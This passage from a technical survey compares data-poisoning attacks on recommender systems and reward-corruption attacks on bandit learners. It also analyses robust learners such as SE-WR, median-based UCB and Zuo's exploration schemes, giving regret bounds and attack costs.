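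The gap between the substitute-model attack and the white-box one also varies. In the later experiments, CLeaR led GSPAttack by about 15% on Douban Movie, by more in other tests, and by over 50% in some. When Qiao and colleagues promoted popular items, GSPAttack was slightly ahead, by 16.4% to 16.2% on MovieLens-100K and 10.0% to 9.4% on MovieLens-1M.

Optimising an attack may gain nothing when there are very few fake users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack of Tang and colleagues with 1 to 15 fake users. With three fake users on MovieLens-1M, the hit rate on WRMF rose only from 5.36% to 5.57%, even though the substitute model was also WRMF. With one fake user, it fell from 5.82% to 5.36%. The two hit rates before the attack differ by more than the apparent gain, so the attack had no measurable effect.

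With ten fake users on Amazon book data, a new attack by Mao and colleagues had a hit rate of 1.14% on WRMF, compared with zero for the older attack. All the hit rates for that dataset are whole multiples of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050, so 1.14% probably means 12 users.

### Tuning and access to data

The researchers behind each of these recent comparisons were presenting their own attack. Yang and colleagues ran the rival attacks with the settings from the original papers, which may not suit new datasets. Xie and colleagues kept earlier settings for parts of the older attacks but tried five values for the main parameter of their own attack, SharpAP. They also show how SharpAP's hit rate varies with that parameter when the victim is LightGCN, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim couldn't use such results to choose a value.

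This kind of tuning could inflate a new attack's lead over older ones. It is less likely to explain the difference between random filling and the older optimised attacks, since these papers use both only as baselines. It is also unlikely to distort the test of matching substitutes much, because that test compares each attack only with itself.

Results are hard to combine across papers because their data differ, a problem that Wang and colleagues built *RecAD* to address. MovieLens-1M alone appears in at least four versions. Xie and colleagues count only five-star ratings as likes, which leaves 226,310 entries. The version in *RecAD* has 567,533, Qiao and colleagues have 575,281, and Mao and colleagues have 797,275. The choice of target also matters. Random filling had no effect on LightGCN when Xie and colleagues drew targets from the whole catalogue, but when Qiao and colleagues promoted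 unpopular films, it raised the hit rate from 0.02% to 0.22%, an increase of only about 12 people.

Access to data may matter more than tuning. Xie and colleagues give the attacker all the genuine ratings, on the grounds that one could collect them from public profiles. *Spattack* (2025) calls such assumptions often unrealistic, because real interaction data are sparse, scattered or private. Qiao and colleagues, in whose comparison simple profiles kept up with CLeaR, trained the attack models on a random quarter of the data. Missing data would hurt an optimised attack far more than random filling, which needs only a list of items. CLeaR would also have had less than white-box knowledge in that test. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, CLeaR ran on a substitute for the victim and so was not a white-box attack. Its results there show what it can do without access to the victim.

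## Learners built to resist attack

The agnostic attacks in earlier sections work on any no-regret learner, even one designed to resist attack. If a learner has regret R(T) without an attack, an attacker who sees its choices can cause linear regret with changes that total order R(T). Zuo states this general limit and credits it to *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). As with the oracle attack, the sooner a learner stops choosing an arm that looks bad, the less an attacker has to change.

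No learner can keep its regret sublinear against every sublinear attack. But designers can increase the tampering an attack requires by accepting more regret. They can also defend much better against an adversary who must act before the learner does.

### Changing rewards before or after the choice

Much of the work on robust bandits assumes that kind of adversary. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, set out this protocol for each round:

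1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and the learner's past choices, and changes any of the rewards.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives its reward, changed or not.

The total corruption is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner plays that arm. Researchers usually call this model "corruption", or an "attack" if the adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice, as in the protocol of Jun and colleagues.

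If the learner randomises, it matters whether the attacker acts before or after seeing the learner's choice. Suppose a site shows an article with 1% probability in each of a million rounds. To corrupt the reward every time the article is shown, an attacker who acts first has to corrupt all million rounds, while one who waits for the choice changes only about 10,000 rewards. UCB doesn't benefit when the attacker has to act first, because the attacker can predict its choices.

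The learner that Lykouris and colleagues designed runs several copies of a simple algorithm in parallel. Each copy plays its arms in turn and drops an arm whose average is clearly too low. Some copies decide quickly, while others are slower and tolerate more corruption. A copy that the learner uses in 1% of rounds receives only about 1% of the corruption, and when a slow copy drops an arm, the faster ones drop it too. Without knowing the total corruption C, the learner has expected regret of order

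(sum over inferior arms of (KC + log T)/gap) × log(KT).

This bound holds for any adversary who acts before the learner makes its choice, so the defence makes both tailored and algorithm-agnostic corruption harder. An attacker who sees the choice before acting avoids the dilution.

### What seeing the choice is worth

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove how much more damage an attacker can do. In their example, one of K arms gives a small fixed reward and the others give nothing. The attacker replaces every non-zero reward with 0 until the total size of the changes reaches the attack budget C.

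With ten arms, a reward of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the attacker can hide the good arm for 10,000 plays. After 50,000 rounds, the learner has played at least five of the arms no more than 10,000 times each. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has spent at least 40,000 rounds on other arms and lost 4,000 in reward. An adversary who acts before the learner chooses an arm has to hide the good arm in every round, even when the learner plays a different one, so the same budget lasts only 10,000 rounds and the learner loses at most 1,000 in reward.

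An attack with budget C can add order KC to any learner's regret, whereas some learners can limit the regret added by corruption of the same size to order C. The attacker in this example doesn't use the learner's algorithm, so the factor of K comes entirely from seeing the learner's choices.

The difference between corruption and attack is larger if the learner doesn't know the budget C. Under corruption, some learners have regret of order log² T plus a term proportional to C, so their regret can become linear only if C grows linearly with T. Under attack, no such guarantee is possible, because a budget of the order of the learner's normal regret is enough to make its regret linear.

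### When the learner knows the attack budget

A learner that knows C can allow for the worst the attacker could do. Wang and colleagues analyse SE-WR, which plays all its remaining arms equally often. After N plays of each, it drops any arm whose average trails the highest by more than

2 × ( √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N ),

where δ is the acceptable risk of error. The first term allows for noise and the second for tampering, since changes that total C can't move the average of N rewards by more than C/N.

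With Δ for the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, the regret is at most of order

(K/Δ) log T + KC,

which matches the lower bound up to constants. Variants that stop eliminating arms early have bounds that don't depend on the gap, √(KT log T) + KC and √(KT(log T + C)). For learners that use data about each visitor, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the best possible bound as d√T + dC, leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

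### What caution costs when nobody attacks

SE-WR can't tell whether an attacker is present, so it applies the wider margin all the time. Suppose a site has two articles, with click rates of 60% and 50%, and runs SE-WR for a million rounds with δ = K/T. Ignoring noise, it drops the weaker article after N showings of each, where

0.1 × N = 2√(28.3 × N) + 2C.

The left side is also the site's regret, so if the site ever drops the weaker article, its regret is more than 2C, however small the gap.

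The table's last column gives the cost of an agnostic attack on the same site. As in the attack by Rangi and colleagues, the attacker erases every click on the better article. Here the attacker stops once the site drops that article.

| Tolerated budget C | Showings of the weaker article, no attack | Regret, no attack | Clicks the attacker erases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,300 | 1,130 | 270 |
| 100 | 15,100 | 1,510 | 670 |
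| 1,000 | 41,700 | 4,170 | 3,360 |
| 10,000 | 253,600 | 25,400 | 26,700 |

To tolerate 10,000 altered clicks, the site gives up about 4% of the clicks it could have had. If C is above about 21,000, the site can't decide between the articles within a million rounds and shows both equally often.

The wider margin also means that tailored attacks have to change the data by a larger amount. Unless the rewards are unusually misleading, an attacker has to change SE-WR's data by more than 2C in total to make it drop the best arm. With C at 10,000, knowing the algorithm could therefore reduce the total change needed from 26,700 to no less than 20,000, a reduction of at most about a quarter.

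Ma and Zhou point out the same relation for adversarial bandits, where an attacker needs less total corruption of the rewards if the learner has a better regret rate. Higher regret helps a learner resist attack only if it comes from collecting more evidence before giving up on an arm. For example, a site could show random articles for 10,000 rounds, discard the data and then start UCB. Its regret would be much higher, but an attacker could wait for UCB to start and then use Zuo's attack with the usual small amount of corruption.

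### When the budget is unknown

A site rarely knows how much tampering to expect. Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of learner for this case.

PE-WR works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It assumes a large attack budget at first, then progressively smaller ones. If it wrongly drops the best arm in a late phase, it still has one that is nearly as good. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors.

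MS-SE-WR runs about log₂ T copies of a variant of SE-WR, each assuming a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on), and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose among them. Its regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) × T^(2/3), depending on the second algorithm.

For a million rounds, ignoring K, constants and logarithms, PE-WR's guarantee fails once the attack budget C reaches about 1,000. The guarantee for the T^(2/3) version of MS-SE-WR doesn't fail until C reaches about 10,000, but its regret bound under even a tiny attack is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for PE-WR. Wang and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If a learner's regret is bounded by T^α + C^β, then β must be at least 1/α, so the bound becomes linear in T by the time C reaches T^α.

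The experiments used ten arms, 200,000 rounds and attack budgets of up to 9,000. Among the learners without knowledge of the budget, only MS-SE-WR kept its regret sublinear at the highest budget. A learner that Lykouris and colleagues designed to withstand corruption failed. However, the attacker used a method that Jun and colleagues wrote for UCB. An attack written for MS-SE-WR might have done far more damage, since none of the guarantees for an unknown budget limits regret to less than 200,000 at the non-zero budgets tested.

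### ExpRb under attack

ExpRb is a version of Exp3 that assumes an attack budget Φ. Its regret is of order √(TK log K) + KΦ log T, so it matches Exp3's rate up to logarithmic factors if Φ is at most of order √T. Ma and Zhou attacked it for a million rounds with the template attack they had used on Exp3. The other arm's loss was always 0, while the target arm's loss was always 0.5 in the easy case and always 1, the maximum, in the hard case.

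| Learner | Assumed budget | Target chosen, easy case | Attack cost, easy case | Target chosen, hard case | Attack cost, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | T^0.5 = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | T^0.7 = 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | T^0.9 = 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Assuming a larger attack budget made the attack less effective and raised its cost. But at the highest setting in the hard case, ExpRb was barely learning from the false losses, because it chose the target close to 50% of the time, as a learner choosing between the two arms at random would. Ignoring constants, its regret bound at that setting is about seven million, which is more than the number of rounds, so the theory gives no guarantee there even without an attack.

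The attacker also exceeded the assumed budget every time, by a factor of 140 in the first hard test and about two in the last, so the tests fell outside ExpRb's guarantee. They show that ExpRb raises the cost of an agnostic attack, but Ma and Zhou didn't try an attack written for ExpRb. The guarantee covers such attacks too, provided they stay within the budget.

### Low regret doesn't rule out manipulation

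All these guarantees limit regret, but the attacker wants the learner to choose a particular arm. A learner with low regret can't play an inferior target nearly all the time in a stochastic bandit with a fixed gap, though it can in an adversarial bandit. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms, where the loss is always 1 − 1/√T for the first arm and 1 for the target. Playing the target in all T rounds adds only √T to the regret.

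If the target loses 1 per round and the best alternative loses 0.999, a learner that always plays the target has a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds. A well-tuned Exp3 has a regret bound of about 1,670, so a learner could meet that guarantee while playing only the target.

Ma and Zhou also describe two products tied for the highest possible click rate. A fair recommender would show them equally often, but one seller could manipulate it into always showing theirs. The site would lose no clicks and have no regret, but the other seller would lose all their exposure. An attack of this kind would not break a regret guarantee, whether or not it was tailored to the recommender's algorithm.

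### Medians against rare but huge changes

Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, limit how often the attacker can act but not how much it can change the reward. In each round, the attacker can change the reward by any amount with probability ρ, regardless of the learner's earlier choices. One enormous change can distort an average, so their learners rank arms by median reward.

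Using the median doesn't protect UCB by itself, because an attacker can make the reward from the best arm's first play hugely negative. That reward is then the arm's median, and UCB never plays the arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore make their median version of UCB play every arm at least about b log t times by round t, where b is a constant. Their median version of epsilon-greedy already explores enough.

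With enough plays, an attacker who alters 30% of an arm's rewards can move its median no further than roughly the 20th or 80th percentile of the true rewards. In Guan and colleagues' simulation, neighbouring arms had means 2 apart and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best arm's median could therefore fall by about 0.84 and the next arm's could rise by as much, which still left the best arm ahead. The order could reverse only if the attacker altered more than about 34% of the rewards.

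The experiments used ten arms and 100,000 rounds, with changes of up to 1,800 in either 12.5% or 30% of rounds. Only the two proposed learners had logarithmic regret. UCB, epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and a median version of UCB without forced exploration all had linear regret.

The defence blocks both tailored and agnostic attacks when the attacker can act only this rarely. The attackers in earlier sections can alter every reward from a non-target arm, and no median can withstand that. However, a single large change is no longer enough, as it is against UCB. The attacker has to alter a fixed share of at least b log T rewards, so the cost of a tailored attack rises from order √(log T) to order log T. The oracle attack already has a cost of order log T, and it still works because subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers the median by that amount.

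Medians are also of little use for clicks. Two articles with click rates of 3% and 5% both have a median reward of 0, so the learner can't rank them.

### Exploration that never stops

Zuo aims for a fixed share of the best possible reward instead of sublinear regret. His learners earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of that reward, where the designer chooses ε, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. This holds against any attack with a sublinear budget.

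The simpler of the two learners, the smoothed response, plays each arm other than the current leader with a constant probability ρ = ε/K. The attacker can't stop these plays, and the true rewards eventually outweigh the false ones. An attacker with a budget of C can mislead the learner for about C/(ρ × gap) rounds.

Zuo tested this on two arms with click rates of 0.5 and 0.2, for 100,000 rounds. The attacker erased clicks on the better arm until a budget of 1,000 ran out. More exploration helped the learner find the better arm sooner but reduced its reward afterwards. By the formula, the attack would last about 67,000 rounds with ρ at 5%, 33,000 with ρ at 10%, and longer than the whole test with ρ at 1%. After recovering, the learner would keep losing 3% of the best possible reward with ρ at 5% and 6% with ρ at 10%.

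As with epsilon-greedy, an attacker who wants the better arm to keep looking worse must cancel the gap on every forced play. The attack cost is about ρ × gap × T, which grows linearly with T and reaches 15,000 over a million rounds with ρ at 5%. Knowing the algorithm doesn't help, because the attacker can't change ρ. The defence therefore raises the cost of both tailored and agnostic attacks. The guarantees for agnostic attacks don't apply to this learner, since its own regret is linear.

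Zuo's other learner, the quantal response, gives each arm a probability proportional to

exp(λ × arm's average / highest average), with λ = 2 log(K/ε).

This learner wastes fewer plays on arms that look very bad, which gives the attacker some influence over exploration again. With two arms and ε = 0.1, an attacker who erases every click on the better arm reduces its share to about one round in 400. A budget of 1,000 erasures then lasts about 800,000 rounds, twelve times as long as against the smoothed response with the same ε. A lasting attack still requires a number of erasures linear in T, but far fewer than against the smoothed response, and the attacker doesn't need to know which learner the site runs.
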